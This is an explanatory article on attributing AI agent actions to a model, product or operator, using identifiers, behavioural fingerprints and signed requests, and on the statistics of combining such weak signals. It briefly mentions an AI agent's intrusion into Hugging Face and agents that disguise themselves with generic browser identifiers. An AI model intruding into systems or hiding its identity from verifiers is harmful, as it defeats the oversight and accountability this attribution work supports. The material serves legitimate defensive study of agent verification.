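# Combining weak signals to verify which AI model or operator issued an action

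## What is being verified, and with which signals

Verifying the source of an AI action means deciding whether a message, purchase, code change or attack came from the AI model and the person or company named as its source. The verifier may be a website owner, a platform's abuse team or a firm checking on its supplier. It uses signals, which are observations that are more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. Most are weak signals, meaning that they are wrong or missing too often for any one of them to settle the claim alone. Verifiers therefore combine several, and how they combine them affects how many impostors they accept and how many genuine agents they reject.

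Suppose a ticket seller's server receives a request to buy four concert seats. The request comes with a claim that ChatGPT's agent sent it, that the agent runs OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it is acting for a paying customer. The seller can check part of this. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the company's cloud browser signs its requests under Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which a bot attaches a digital signature and the website checks it against a public key. Each request carries three extra headers (lines of metadata) containing the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the name of the signing site. If the signature is valid, the seller knows that the request came from ChatGPT, but the three headers don't identify the model or the customer.

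*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes headers that would fill the gap, with entries such as "claude/sonnet-4" for the agent and its version and "user/anonymous" for the person it represents. Anyone can write such a header, so the paper also proposes that senders sign it. The signature would show only that the holder of the key wrote "sonnet-4", not that this model chose the seats.

### The questions inside "who did this"

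The ticket seller's claim bundles together at least five questions.

| Level | Question | Answer claimed in the ticket case |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Which line of models produced the decisions? | GPT |
| Exact version | Which release within that line? | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Agent product | Which software put the model to work? | ChatGPT's agent |
| Account | Whose login or key do the model calls run under? | The customer's ChatGPT account |
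| Legal operator | Which person or organisation runs the agent and answers for it? | The customer, or the customer's employer |

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws different distinctions, separating the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions and tools), the workload (one running copy of the software) and the authority that a person or company has delegated to it. The workload level is useful because thousands of copies of one agent can run at the same moment, so "ChatGPT's agent" doesn't identify which copy requested four seats.

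Proving the source of an action at one level, such as the model, usually doesn't prove it at the others, such as the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that almost all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A seller who proved that a GPT model picked the seats would therefore still have a long list of possible products. Knowing the product may not identify the model either, because nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different providers.

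In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source agent frameworks (AutoGen, Skyvern and Browser Use) on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and could still tell them apart by their network connections and browser behaviour. The differences must come from the software around the model. A match with "Browser Use" is therefore good evidence of which product acted, but very little evidence of which model it was running.

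A claim about which model acted may concern a model family, one version, a deployed endpoint (the service address that answers requests) or the routing of a single request. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) draw these distinctions in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, which presents LIDAR, a method for checking which model drives a coding agent. Evidence for one kind of claim does not prove the others. A provider or intermediary can advertise one model and send some requests to another, so passing a test on Monday does not prove which model bought a ticket on Tuesday. Where a provider uses one name for several versions, Wang and colleagues let a claim cover the whole set of documented aliases.

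Knowing the company doesn't identify the product either. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) divides the traffic of language-model bots into crawls that collect training data, fetches triggered by a user's question, and visits by agents that browse and act. A ticket seller might well want to block the crawls and welcome the agents that buy tickets, but it can't separate them if it knows only that a request came from OpenAI.

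The largest gap is between identifying the product and identifying the person using it. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, an entry in a public directory of bots, lists OpenAI as the agent's operator but gives its access as "intermediary", which means that end users can control it. Cloudflare uses "operator" for the company that runs the service, whereas the last row of the table uses it for whoever runs the agent for their own purposes and holds the account behind it. Lee's *The age of agents* makes the same distinction for remote browsing platforms such as Browserbase and Anchor Browser, where the platform signs the request but its customers direct the agent.

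Identifying an account doesn't necessarily identify a person. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys (password-like codes that programs present to services). A shared key may be traceable only to a department. When a business builds an agent on another company's platform, responsibility can be disputed even if the records are complete. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built with HubSpot's Breeze as a joint product of HubSpot and the business customer, neither of which can see everything the other contributed.

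Different parties also hold the evidence for the different levels. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* by Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), the affected service sees the action and the network traffic, the model vendor sees the model calls and the account, and neither can connect the two alone. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately found odd activity inside one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew whose agent it had been until the two investigations were combined.

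### Checking one claim and searching among many

The ticket seller starts with a name and has to decide whether one stated claim holds, with "yes", "no" and "can't tell" as the possible answers. Hugging Face had no name to start from, so it had to search among every vendor and account that might have been responsible.

Searching many candidates for the source is harder than checking a single claim, because false matches add up. Suppose a test wrongly accepts one false claim in ten. If it is run on 24 candidate models, one of which is the true source, it will on average also accept 2.3 of the 23 wrong ones. With thousands of accounts instead of 24 models, it would accept hundreds of wrong ones. This is one reason Chocron and colleagues have the vendor search its logs only within a narrow time window, which reduces the number of candidates before matching begins.

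A search that always returns the best match will also give a wrong answer when the true source isn't on the list. Wang and colleagues call this the open-set problem. Their method first finds the registered model that fits best, then separately decides whether the fit is good enough to accept. The outcome supports the claim, contradicts it, or is "unknown". An "unknown" doesn't identify the model at work, and it isn't proof of fraud, because the verifier may never have collected samples from that model.

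### Identifiers, behavioural fingerprints and attestations

**Identifiers** are names or credentials that a sender gives for itself, such as a user-agent string (the line of text a browser or bot sends to identify itself), an agent card, or an account number. OpenAI, for instance, publishes its bots' user-agent strings and the ranges of internet addresses they use. The strings identify the company and product but not the model.

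Identifiers are easy to copy, but they can also mislead when no one has falsified them. OpenAI warns that the version number in its user-agent strings may change, and a website that requires an exact match would then reject the genuine bot. The programmer Simon Willison captured a request from ChatGPT's agent in which the user-agent string described Chrome on a Mac while another header gave the platform as Linux. A verifier that looks for such contradictions would flag the request as disguised, although it was genuine and a third header, Signature-Agent, named ChatGPT. An accurate identifier sometimes names a different company from the one operating the AI. In the tests reported in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), material from the test websites reached Claude through Bravebot, a third-party search crawler.

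Often there is no usable identifier. The same tests traced content in the chatbot Solar to visits under ordinary Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge user-agent strings. One reason, according to *FP-Agent* (2026), is that many browsing agents are built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and inherit its generic string. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, only seven of 30 agents published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges. Six used Chrome-like strings and local or residential addresses, so their traffic looks like that of people browsing at home.

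**Behavioural fingerprints** are statistical patterns in what a system writes or does. LIDAR gives a good idea of what they measure. It sets a coding agent six small repair jobs and records 272 features of how the agent goes about them, among them whether it runs a test after its last edit and what it does when a test fails for a passing technical reason. On one such job DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 did the same but read the changed file again before finishing. (Watermarks are a neighbouring kind of evidence: marks that an owner puts into outputs or actions on purpose, where a fingerprint relies on habits that are already there.)

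Fingerprints will sometimes be wrong even when no one is trying to deceive the verifier, because a model may approach the same task differently on a second run, and two versions from one family may approach it the same way. A model can also behave differently depending on its harness, the software that gives it tools and returns the results. Wang and colleagues therefore collected separate reference samples for each of the three harnesses they tested. A verifier whose samples come from the wrong harness could reject a true claim with high confidence.

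A fingerprint is missing when there is too little behaviour to measure or nothing to compare it with. Our ticket buyer may load two pages and pay, which gives little data for statistics. A model released last week has no reference samples, and LIDAR has not been tested with an unknown harness.

**Attestations** are cryptographically signed statements about which key, software or hardware produced something. They can cover surprisingly little. Castle's *how to authenticate openai operator requests using http message signatures* reproduces a signed request from OpenAI's agent. The signature covers the website's name, the type of request, the path of the page and the header that names ChatGPT, and it expires after an hour. It covers neither the model nor the body of the request, which might contain the number of seats. Attestations of running software have a similar limit. Ramil, Al Kafi and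 colleagues (2026) note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that a credential from SPIFFE, an industry standard for giving credentials to programs in a data centre, shows which machine or container is running but not which model weights are inside it.

Forging a valid signature without the key is practically impossible, so accidental failures mostly affect genuine senders. OpenAI advises website owners on its help page to make sure that intermediate proxies preserve the three signature headers, because a genuine request that loses them can be blocked. Bugs in the receiver's code can also make a valid signature look invalid. When the ticket marketplace SeatGeek wrote its own check for ChatGPT's signatures, its engineers ran into three such bugs, which were misplaced quotation marks, a path that wrongly included the query part of the address, and an assumption that the signed fields always come in the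 same order. The opposite error usually occurs when the verifier takes a valid signature as proof of which model or customer was behind the request.

The bigger weakness is that many agents don't sign their requests. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in the index that did so at the end of 2025. Outside that sample, Lee's 2025 announcement lists Browserbase, Anchor Browser and the open-source agent Goose among the first "signed agents" that Cloudflare recognised. But signing is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* notes that it can't help with agents that prefer not to identify themselves.

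### Measuring the errors

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of true claims that it rejects. Both are easy to confuse with the share of all claims that are false, which has a different denominator. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) examined visits to one institution's websites and flagged those that came from a network the named bot hardly ever uses. It flagged as possibly fake 33 of 9,103 visits under the name Googlebot (about 0.4%) and 381 of 15,132 under Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu (about 2.5%). These percentages estimate how often a claim is false. A given check's false acceptance rate would be the share of fake visits that it accepts.

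Published rates need the same care. Wang and colleagues count a false acceptance whenever LIDAR accepts an unregistered model as any registered model. The ticket seller would want to know how often another model passes as GPT-5.6 Sol specifically, and that rate could be much lower.

Many signals are scores, so the verifier has to choose a threshold, the score at which it starts to accept. A stricter threshold accepts fewer impostors but also rejects more genuine senders. In its main tests, LIDAR correctly identified and accepted 71% to 76% of samples from registered models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from unregistered ones. When Wang and colleagues divided their calibration data differently, which led to stricter decisions, false acceptances fell to 2.5% and correct acceptances fell to about 59%.

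The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. It reduces a range of thresholds to one number, which is useful for comparing two fingerprints. It's a poor guide to setting the threshold, though, because the two errors rarely do equal harm. For example, a false rejection might lose a ticket sale, while a false acceptance might allow credit card fraud.

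The likelihood ratio measures how strong a single result is as evidence. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 means the result supports the claim, below 1 means it counts against the claim, and exactly 1 means it does neither. A pass and a failure have separate ratios, so either can be much stronger evidence than the other.

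### A running example

The following numbers are invented. They describe three signals that the ticket seller might collect to check one claim, that the request came from the named agent. A missing signal counts as a failure.

| Signal | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 0.07 |
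| Behavioural fingerprint | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| Attestation | 80% | 1% | 80 | 0.20 |

The ratio of a pass is the share of true claims that pass divided by the share of false claims that pass. For the identifier, this is 95 / 30, or about 3.2. The ratio of a failure uses the shares that fail, which are 5% of true claims and 70% of false ones, giving 5 / 70, or about 0.07. A seller who relied on the identifier alone would accept 30% of false claims and reject 5% of true ones. With the attestation alone, the seller would accept 1% and reject 20%. The fingerprint's threshold gives it a 10% error rate in both directions, so its equal error rate is 10%.

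A valid attestation is by far the strongest evidence for the claim (80), but a failed one is the weakest evidence against it, because one in five genuine requests arrives without a valid signature. A correct identifier adds little support because impostors copy it. Genuine agents nearly always give their own name correctly, so a wrong name (0.07) is the strongest evidence in the table against the claim.

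The seller can multiply the likelihood ratios only if the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once it is fixed whether the claim is true, knowing one signal's value doesn't help predict another's. Among genuine requests, for example, those with a wrong identifier should be no more likely than the rest to lack a signature. This condition can easily fail, such as when a company proxy replaces the user-agent string with its own and drops any header it doesn't recognise. A genuine request that passes through the proxy arrives with the wrong name and no signature, and a seller who multiplied the ratios would count the proxy's interference as two independent pieces of evidence against the claim.

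## Theory: multiplying and adding evidence

If the ticket seller's three signals are conditionally independent, it follows from Bayes' theorem that the correct way to combine them is to multiply their likelihood ratios. Many systems average probabilities instead. Averaging only roughly approximates multiplying, but a single faulty signal distorts an average much less than a product.

### The product rule

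Bayes' theorem describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Fellner, Ulery and colleagues (2006), in *Fusion by Logistic Regression*, part of a study of fingerprint and face matching for the US standards agency NIST, use the theorem in a form equivalent to this:

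odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio of the signal

The odds before the signal are the prior odds, and the odds after it are the posterior odds.

With several signals, the theorem uses their joint likelihood ratio, which is the ratio for the whole combination of results. Measuring it directly takes a lot of data because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Three pass/fail signals have eight combinations, ten have 1,024, and signals that are scores have many more.

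Conditional independence removes this difficulty, as *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) showed for classifiers, which are programs that assign an object to one of several classes. A verifier has two classes, T (the claim is true) and F (the claim is false), and R signals, x₁ to x_R. The derivation has four steps.

1. The verifier should choose whichever class is more probable given all the signals together, so it compares P(T | x₁, …, x_R) with P(F | x₁, …, x_R).
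2. By Bayes' theorem, P(T | x₁, …, x_R) = P(T) × p(x₁, …, x_R | T) / p(x₁, …, x_R). The last term is the same for both classes, so the comparison doesn't depend on it.
3. Under conditional independence, p(x₁, …, x_R | T) = p(x₁ | T) × … × p(x_R | T), and likewise for F.
4. The verifier therefore accepts the claim if P(T) × p(x₁ | T) × … × p(x_R | T) is larger than P(F) × p(x₁ | F) × … × p(x_R | F).

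Dividing the first product in step 4 by the second gives the posterior odds, which equal the prior odds times each signal's likelihood ratio. In the ticket example, three passes have ratios of about 3.17, 9 and 80, which multiply to about 2,280. If 1% of such claims are true, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 2,280 to 99, or about 23 to 1. The claim is then about 96% likely to be true.

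*On the Product Rule for Classification Problems* (2013) derives a version without the prior by assuming that all classes are equally probable at the start. It also gives the rule a geometric meaning. If each signal is a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution, the product rule picks the class whose typical values are closest to the observed ones, where distance is the sum of the squared differences, with less weight on measurements that vary a lot.

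Signals often arrive as probabilities rather than likelihood ratios, and multiplying those requires a correction. Each probability already contains the prior, so multiplying R of them counts the prior R times. Kittler and colleagues remove the extra copies by dividing by the prior R − 1 times:

P(T | x₁) × … × P(T | x_R) / P(T)^(R − 1)

The correction makes a big difference when the prior is far from one half. With a 1% prior, the identifier alone raises the ticket seller's probability to 3.1%, the fingerprint alone to 8.3%, and the attestation alone to 44.7%. If the seller multiplied these three probabilities, multiplied the three corresponding probabilities that the claim is false, and compared the two products, they would conclude that the claim is only 0.2% likely to be true. Dividing out the extra priors on both sides gives 96% again.

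### Base rates

The base rate is the share of all claims that are true, and it serves as the prior before anyone looks at the signals. People often ignore it. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) illustrate the mistake with a cancer test that detects 98% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 3% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has cancer, a person with a positive result has only about a 25% chance of being ill, because false alarms among the many healthy people outnumber the detected cancers.

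The same thing happens to the ticket seller. At a 1% base rate, 100 of 10,000 requests are genuine and 9,900 are not. The attestation passes for 80 of the genuine requests and 99 of the false ones, so a valid signature by itself leaves the claim more likely false than true. All three signals pass for about 68 genuine requests and 3 false ones.

| Prior probability that the claim is true | After a valid attestation alone | After all three signals pass |
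|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.6% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 70% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 98.8% | 99.96% |

The top row resembles a search among 5,000 accounts that are equally likely to be responsible. Passing three checks would almost settle a single claim, but in this search an account that passes all three is still less than 50% likely to be the one responsible.

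A high base rate has the opposite effect. In the crawler traffic study described earlier, only about 0.4% of visits under the name Googlebot looked fake. If the ticket seller's ratios applied there, a failed attestation would reduce the probability that such a visit was genuine from 99.6% to about 98%. Rejecting every visit with a failed attestation would mostly turn away the real Googlebot.

The verifier also has to choose the right population for the base rate. The relevant number is the share of requests *claiming* to come from ChatGPT's agent that really do, not the agent's share of all requests, which may be tiny. If the verifier starts with the share of all requests, the claim is evidence and needs its own likelihood ratio. Starting with the share among claimants and then applying a ratio for the claim would count the claim twice.

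### The best possible trade between the two errors

The likelihood ratio is still the right quantity to use when a verifier doesn't know the base rate, or cares mainly about keeping false acceptances below a fixed limit. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, from *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), applies when the verifier knows how the signals behave for true claims and for false ones. For any allowed false acceptance rate, the verifier makes the fewest false rejections by accepting claims whose joint likelihood ratio is above a threshold.

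The ticket seller's eight possible combinations of results show why. The table lists them in order of likelihood ratio, and the last two columns in each row give the error rates if the seller accepts that combination and every one above it.

| Identifier, fingerprint, attestation | Share of true claims | Share of false claims | Likelihood ratio | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
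| pass, pass, pass | 68.4% | 0.03% | 2,280 | 0.03% | 31.6% |
| fail, pass, pass | 3.6% | 0.07% | 51 | 0.10% | 28.0% |
| pass, fail, pass | 7.6% | 0.27% | 28 | 0.37% | 20.4% |
| pass, pass, fail | 17.1% | 2.97% | 5.8 | 3.34% | 3.3% |
| fail, fail, pass | 0.4% | 0.63% | 0.63 | 3.97% | 2.9% |
| fail, pass, fail | 0.9% | 6.93% | 0.13 | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| pass, fail, fail | 1.9% | 26.7% | 0.07 | 37.6% | 0.1% |
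| fail, fail, fail | 0.1% | 62.4% | 0.002 | 100% | 0% |

Each row that the seller accepts adds to both the true acceptance rate and the false acceptance rate, and the row's likelihood ratio is the first increase divided by the second. For any limit on the false acceptance rate, the seller gets the most true acceptances by starting at the top, where the ratio is highest, and working down.

Relying on the attestation alone means accepting the first, second, third and fifth rows, for a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 20%. This spends 0.63 points of the budget on the fifth row, whose ratio is below 1. The seller could spend those points on the fourth row instead, by accepting about a fifth of the requests in it at random. False acceptances would stay at 1%, and false rejections would fall to about 17%. (Few real verifiers would accept requests at random. With scores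 instead of passes and failures, the steps between rows become small enough that they don't need to.)

Fellner and colleagues note that the prior doesn't affect this list of achievable error rates. The prior and how harmful each error is only determine how far down the list to go. If both errors are equally harmful and 1% of claims are true, the seller should require a ratio above 99, which only the first row meets. If half of all claims are true, a ratio above 1 is enough, and the first four rows qualify.

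Neyman and Pearson compare this choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges should have to agree before a court convicts. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and the danger to the public. Mathematics can show how to control and minimise the risks, they write, but the investigator has to decide on the balance. They also present their tests as rules of behaviour that keep errors rare in the long run, without establishing whether a particular hypothesis is true. A seller can therefore know that its rule accepts only 0.37% of false claims, but it also needs the prior to work out how likely the latest request is to be genuine.

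The lemma applies to the joint ratio whether or not the signals are conditionally independent, but the product rule gives the joint ratio only if they are independent within each class. When they aren't, a verifier can estimate the joint ratio from data. *Likelihood ratio based biometric score fusion* (2008) proposes a way to do this that can handle correlated scores. But as Fellner and colleagues note, the data become sparser with each additional signal, so the estimated ratio becomes less certain. A verifier often has to choose between the optimal rule with a badly estimated joint ratio and the simpler product rule, whose independence assumption is only partly true.

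### Adding logarithms is the product rule

Verifiers often work with the logarithms of likelihood ratios, because adding is easier than multiplying and the product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store. In base 10, the ratios for the ticket seller's three passes have logarithms of 0.501, 0.954 and 1.903, which add up to 3.358. Raising 10 to that power gives 2,280 again. Adding the logarithm of the prior odds of 1 to 99, which is −1.996, gives 1.362, which corresponds to odds of 23 to 1.

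Adding log-likelihood ratios is the product rule in a different notation. The sum rule adds or averages the probabilities themselves and can lead to different decisions. Poh (2006), in a thesis on combining biometric systems, describes probabilities and log-likelihood ratios as equivalent in theory but finds log-likelihood ratios much more useful in practice. For a single signal, either can be calculated from the other once the prior is known, but averaging the probabilities of several signals is not equivalent to adding their log-likelihood ratios.

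The literature makes multiplying and adding evidence easy to confuse. *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques* (Ulery, Fellner and colleagues, 2006) lists "product of likelihood ratios" and "logistic regression" as separate techniques. In its tests, both multiplied the signals' ratios, although the second did so by adding logarithms. They differed in how they estimated each ratio. The first modelled the scores of true and false matches separately and divided one by the other, while the second fitted a curve directly to the logarithm of the ratio. *Neyman-Pearson biometric score fusion as an extension of the sum rule* (2007) expresses the optimal rule as a sum. It does this by first putting each score on a logarithmic scale of false acceptance rates, and the result holds only for systems whose two error rates trade off in a particular way. Readers therefore need to check what is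 being added when a paper or a vendor's manual uses the word "sum".

### The sum rule as an approximation

Kittler and colleagues derive the sum rule from the product rule by adding a second assumption, that each signal barely moves the prior. They write the probability after one signal as

P(T | xᵢ) = P(T) × (1 + δᵢ)

where δᵢ is much smaller than 1. Putting this into the corrected product of probabilities cancels the extra priors and leaves

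P(T) × (1 + δ₁) × (1 + δ₂) × … × (1 + δ_R)

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, plus each δ, plus products of two or more δs. If the δs are around 0.05, a product of two is only around 0.0025, so Kittler and colleagues drop these terms:

P(T) × (1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_R)

Since P(T) × δᵢ is just the change that signal i makes to the prior, P(T | xᵢ) − P(T), the expression is the same as

(1 − R) × P(T) + P(T | x₁) + … + P(T | x_R)

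The verifier calculates this number for T and for F and chooses whichever has the larger number. If the two priors are equal, the first term is the same for both, so the verifier only needs to compare the average probabilities.

The approximation is excellent for very weak signals. Suppose the prior is one half and three signals give probabilities of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The exact product rule gives 0.5598 and the sum formula gives 0.5600. (The plain average is 0.52. It leads to the same decision, but it understates how much three weak signals support the claim when they agree.)

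It does not hold for the ticket seller's signals. With a 1% prior, a valid attestation raises the probability to 44.7%, so its δ is about 44, when it should be much smaller than 1. After three passes, the product rule gives 96%, the sum formula gives 0.54, and the plain average gives 19%. Kittler and colleagues acknowledge that their second assumption is unrealistic in most applications and that it introduces gross errors when the signals are informative.

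They also defend the first assumption, conditional independence, only in part. They argue that it holds in some applications and is a workable approximation in many others. They add that people routinely use the resulting rules anyway, so it is useful to know what those rules assume.

Averaging the probabilities that the signals give is exact when exactly one signal is trustworthy and the verifier has no idea which. This assumption would be strange for an identifier and a signature that measure separate things. It makes more sense for three versions of the same fingerprinting test when the verifier doesn't know which version suits the agent's harness.

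An average can also never be higher than its highest input. Three independent signals that each give a probability of 0.9, starting from an even prior, average to 0.9. The product rule gives 0.9986, because each signal adds evidence. A verifier that requires 99% confidence could never reach that level by averaging signals of this strength, however many it collected.

### The veto problem

The product rule has a serious practical weakness because one signal with a probability near zero can cancel all the others. For example, suppose a genuine ticket request has an even prior. It passes the identifier check, which gives a probability of 0.76, and the fingerprint check, which gives 0.90. But the attestation check has a bug, like one SeatGeek's engineers found in theirs, and returns 0.001. The product rule then gives about 0.03 and the seller rejects the customer, whereas averaging the three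 probabilities gives 0.55.

Kittler and colleagues call the product a severe rule for this reason. In the worst case, every signal has to support a claim before the verifier can accept it. For one 6 in their tests on handwritten digits, three classifiers put the probability that it was a 6 at 0.97, 1.00 and 1.00, while a fourth put it at 0.00. The product is zero, and no further evidence could raise it, whereas the average is 0.74. Because of cases like this, the product rule ranked last among the rules they tried on the digits.

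The multiplication is one problem in the ticket example, and the number 0.001 is the other. By the seller's own figures, a failed attestation has a likelihood ratio of 0.20, which with an even prior is a probability of 0.168. Multiplying with 0.168 instead of 0.001 gives 0.85, and the customer gets the tickets.

| Rule | Attestation passes (0.988) | Attestation fails, scored correctly (0.168) | Attestation fails, scored wrongly (0.001) |
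|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9996 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

So the verifier can keep the product rule if it prevents unjustified extremes. Fellner and colleagues had the same problem with face and fingerprint matchers, some of which return an exact 0 for a clear mismatch, for example to save computing time. Those zeros were common among true matches as well as false ones. They treated 0 as a separate result and measured its likelihood ratio like any other. If a fingerprinting tool returned 0 for 2% of genuine agents and 40% of impostors, a 0 would have a ratio of 0.05, which is strong evidence against the claim but could still be outweighed by other evidence.

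The minimum, median and maximum in the table are further rules that Kittler and colleagues obtain from the first two. They start from the fact that when you multiply probabilities, the result is never larger than the smallest of them, which in turn is never larger than the average, which is never larger than the largest. Replacing the product with its upper bound gives the minimum rule, and replacing the sum with its upper bound gives the maximum rule. (The bound applies to the raw product, which is 0.68 in the first column. The table shows it after dividing by the total for both classes so that the two probabilities add up to 1. Masakuna, Utete and Kroon (2020), in *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs*, include this step in their definition of the rule.)

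These bounds can be very loose. When all three signals pass, the minimum is 0.76, although the combined evidence is worth 0.9996. The minimum also keeps the veto, since a single bad value determines it. The maximum has the reverse weakness, because one signal that is wrongly confident in a false claim is enough to get that claim accepted. If the seller sets a threshold of 0.7, the minimum exceeds it only when every signal does, and the maximum exceeds it when at least one does. Ulery and colleagues make the same point about a related pair of rules, which they treat as AND and OR.

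If the verifier has no such threshold and just compares the two classes, the minimum and maximum rules always give the same answer, because with two classes both depend on which signal is furthest from one half. With the faulty attestation, the largest probability for T is 0.90, but the largest for F is 0.999, so even the maximum rule rejects the customer.

The median rule has a different justification. An outlier can distort an average, and taking the median is a standard way to reduce its influence. In the ticket example, the faulty value affects the median no more than an ordinary failure would. But the median also ignores how extreme a correct value is, so a signal that correctly assigns the claim a near-zero probability has no more influence than one that assigns it a slightly low probability.

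### Small errors in the estimates

The veto is an extreme case of a more general problem. Verifiers never know the true probabilities and have to estimate them from samples. Kittler and colleagues therefore ask what happens to each rule when every estimate is slightly off. They write the estimate for signal i as the true probability Pᵢ plus an error eᵢ. The product of the estimates is then approximately

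(P₁ × … × P_R) × (1 + e₁/P₁ + … + e_R/P_R)

and their sum is exactly

(P₁ + … + P_R) × (1 + (e₁ + … + e_R) / (P₁ + … + P_R))

The product rule divides each error by its own probability. Since probabilities are below 1, this amplifies the error, and the smaller the probability, the greater the amplification. The sum rule divides the total error by the total probability, which for the most probable class is usually above 1, so the error shrinks.

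Suppose the true probabilities are 0.76, 0.90 and 0.05, and the verifier estimates the last one as 0.10. This error of 0.05 doubles the raw product but increases the sum by only 3%. The same error on the 0.90 would change the product by less than 6%. Small probabilities are also hard to estimate, because the verifier has to observe rare events. A fingerprint result that appears in one genuine session out of a thousand might not appear in a reference sample of 200, and the verifier might then estimate its probability as zero.

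Kittler and colleagues use this analysis to explain why the sum rule came out ahead in their identity-verification test even though it rests on stronger assumptions. They call it a plausible explanation, or at least a contributing factor, and that caution seems right. The formula for the product assumes that each error is much smaller than the probability it affects. That assumption fails in a veto, so the formula can't describe the worst cases. The sum for the less probable class can also be below 1, and then its errors grow instead of shrinking. A rule that reacts less to errors also reacts less to real evidence. When all three ticket signals pass, small mistakes in the estimates barely change the average of 0.88, but the average also misses most of what the signals show together.

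Which rule is better therefore depends on how well the verifier knows its signals. Ulery and colleagues found the product of likelihood ratios the most accurate of eight techniques, but they had large datasets and modelled the score distributions painstakingly. They attribute the success of such techniques mostly to this preparation, after which the signals only need to be added or multiplied. A website owner with a few dozen confirmed visits from a new agent can't model the distributions nearly as well, and so has more reason to average.

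### When the choice makes no difference

A verifier with only two signals may not have to choose between adding and multiplying them. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001), in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, prove that the arithmetic mean (the sum rule) and the geometric mean (which chooses the same class as the product rule) lead to the same decision when there are two classes, two classifiers, and probabilities that add up to 1. They also prove that the rules are equivalent only in this case.

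The first result follows from simple algebra. Let a and b be the probabilities that the two signals give to the claim. The product rule accepts the claim if ab is larger than (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals 1 − a − b + ab. Subtracting ab from both sides and rearranging gives a + b > 1, which is the same as an average above one half. In an example from Masakuna and colleagues, one classifier gives a class a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8. The average is 0.55 and the product rule gives 0.63, so both rules choose that class.

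Once there are three or more signals, multiplying and averaging can give different results, as they do with the faulty attestation. One signal can count against the other two strongly enough to reverse the product's result while the average stays above one half.

The equivalence also depends on a threshold of one half, which suits a verifier only if true and false claims are equally common and accepting a false claim is as harmful as rejecting a true one. Suppose the ticket seller wants to be 95% sure, and two signals give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80. The seller would reject the claim using the average, which is 0.875, but accept it using the product rule, which gives 0.987. For most verifiers, the choice of rule can change the decision even with two signals.

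### Scoring a missing signal

A verifier will often lack one of its signals, and many methods can't proceed without a value for each, as *On Missing Scores in Evolving Multibiometric Systems* (2024) notes. The worst solution is to enter a zero, because under the product rule a single zero makes the combined score zero, regardless of the other signals.

A better approach is to treat "missing" as another possible result, with its own likelihood ratio based on how often the signal is missing for true claims and for false ones. Fellner and colleagues handle special values this way. One of their fingerprint matchers sometimes returned −1, possibly meaning that it couldn't make a reliable comparison, and their model gives that value its own term.

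If the signal is missing for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as a crash in the seller's own logging system, the ratio is 1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the product rule can leave the signal out. With an even prior, the identifier and fingerprint alone then give 0.97. The sum rule should also leave the signal out and average the two remaining values, which gives 0.83. Filling the gap with a neutral 0.5 would lower the average to 0.72, and filling it with a zero would lower it to 0.55.

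A missing signal is often informative. The running example counts a missing signature as a failed attestation, with a ratio of 0.20, but the seller could treat missing and invalid signatures separately. Suppose that 19% of genuine requests and 90% of false ones have no signature, while 1% of genuine requests and 9% of false ones have an invalid signature. A missing signature then has a ratio of 0.21 and an invalid one 0.11, so an invalid signature is stronger evidence against the claim.

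These numbers have to be measured separately for each agent. A missing signature counts against a request that claims to come from ChatGPT's agent, because that agent normally signs its requests. Many other agents never sign, so for them a missing signature is about equally likely whether the request is genuine or false, and the ratio is close to 1. A seller who applied ChatGPT's ratio to every agent would reject many genuine requests from agents that never sign.

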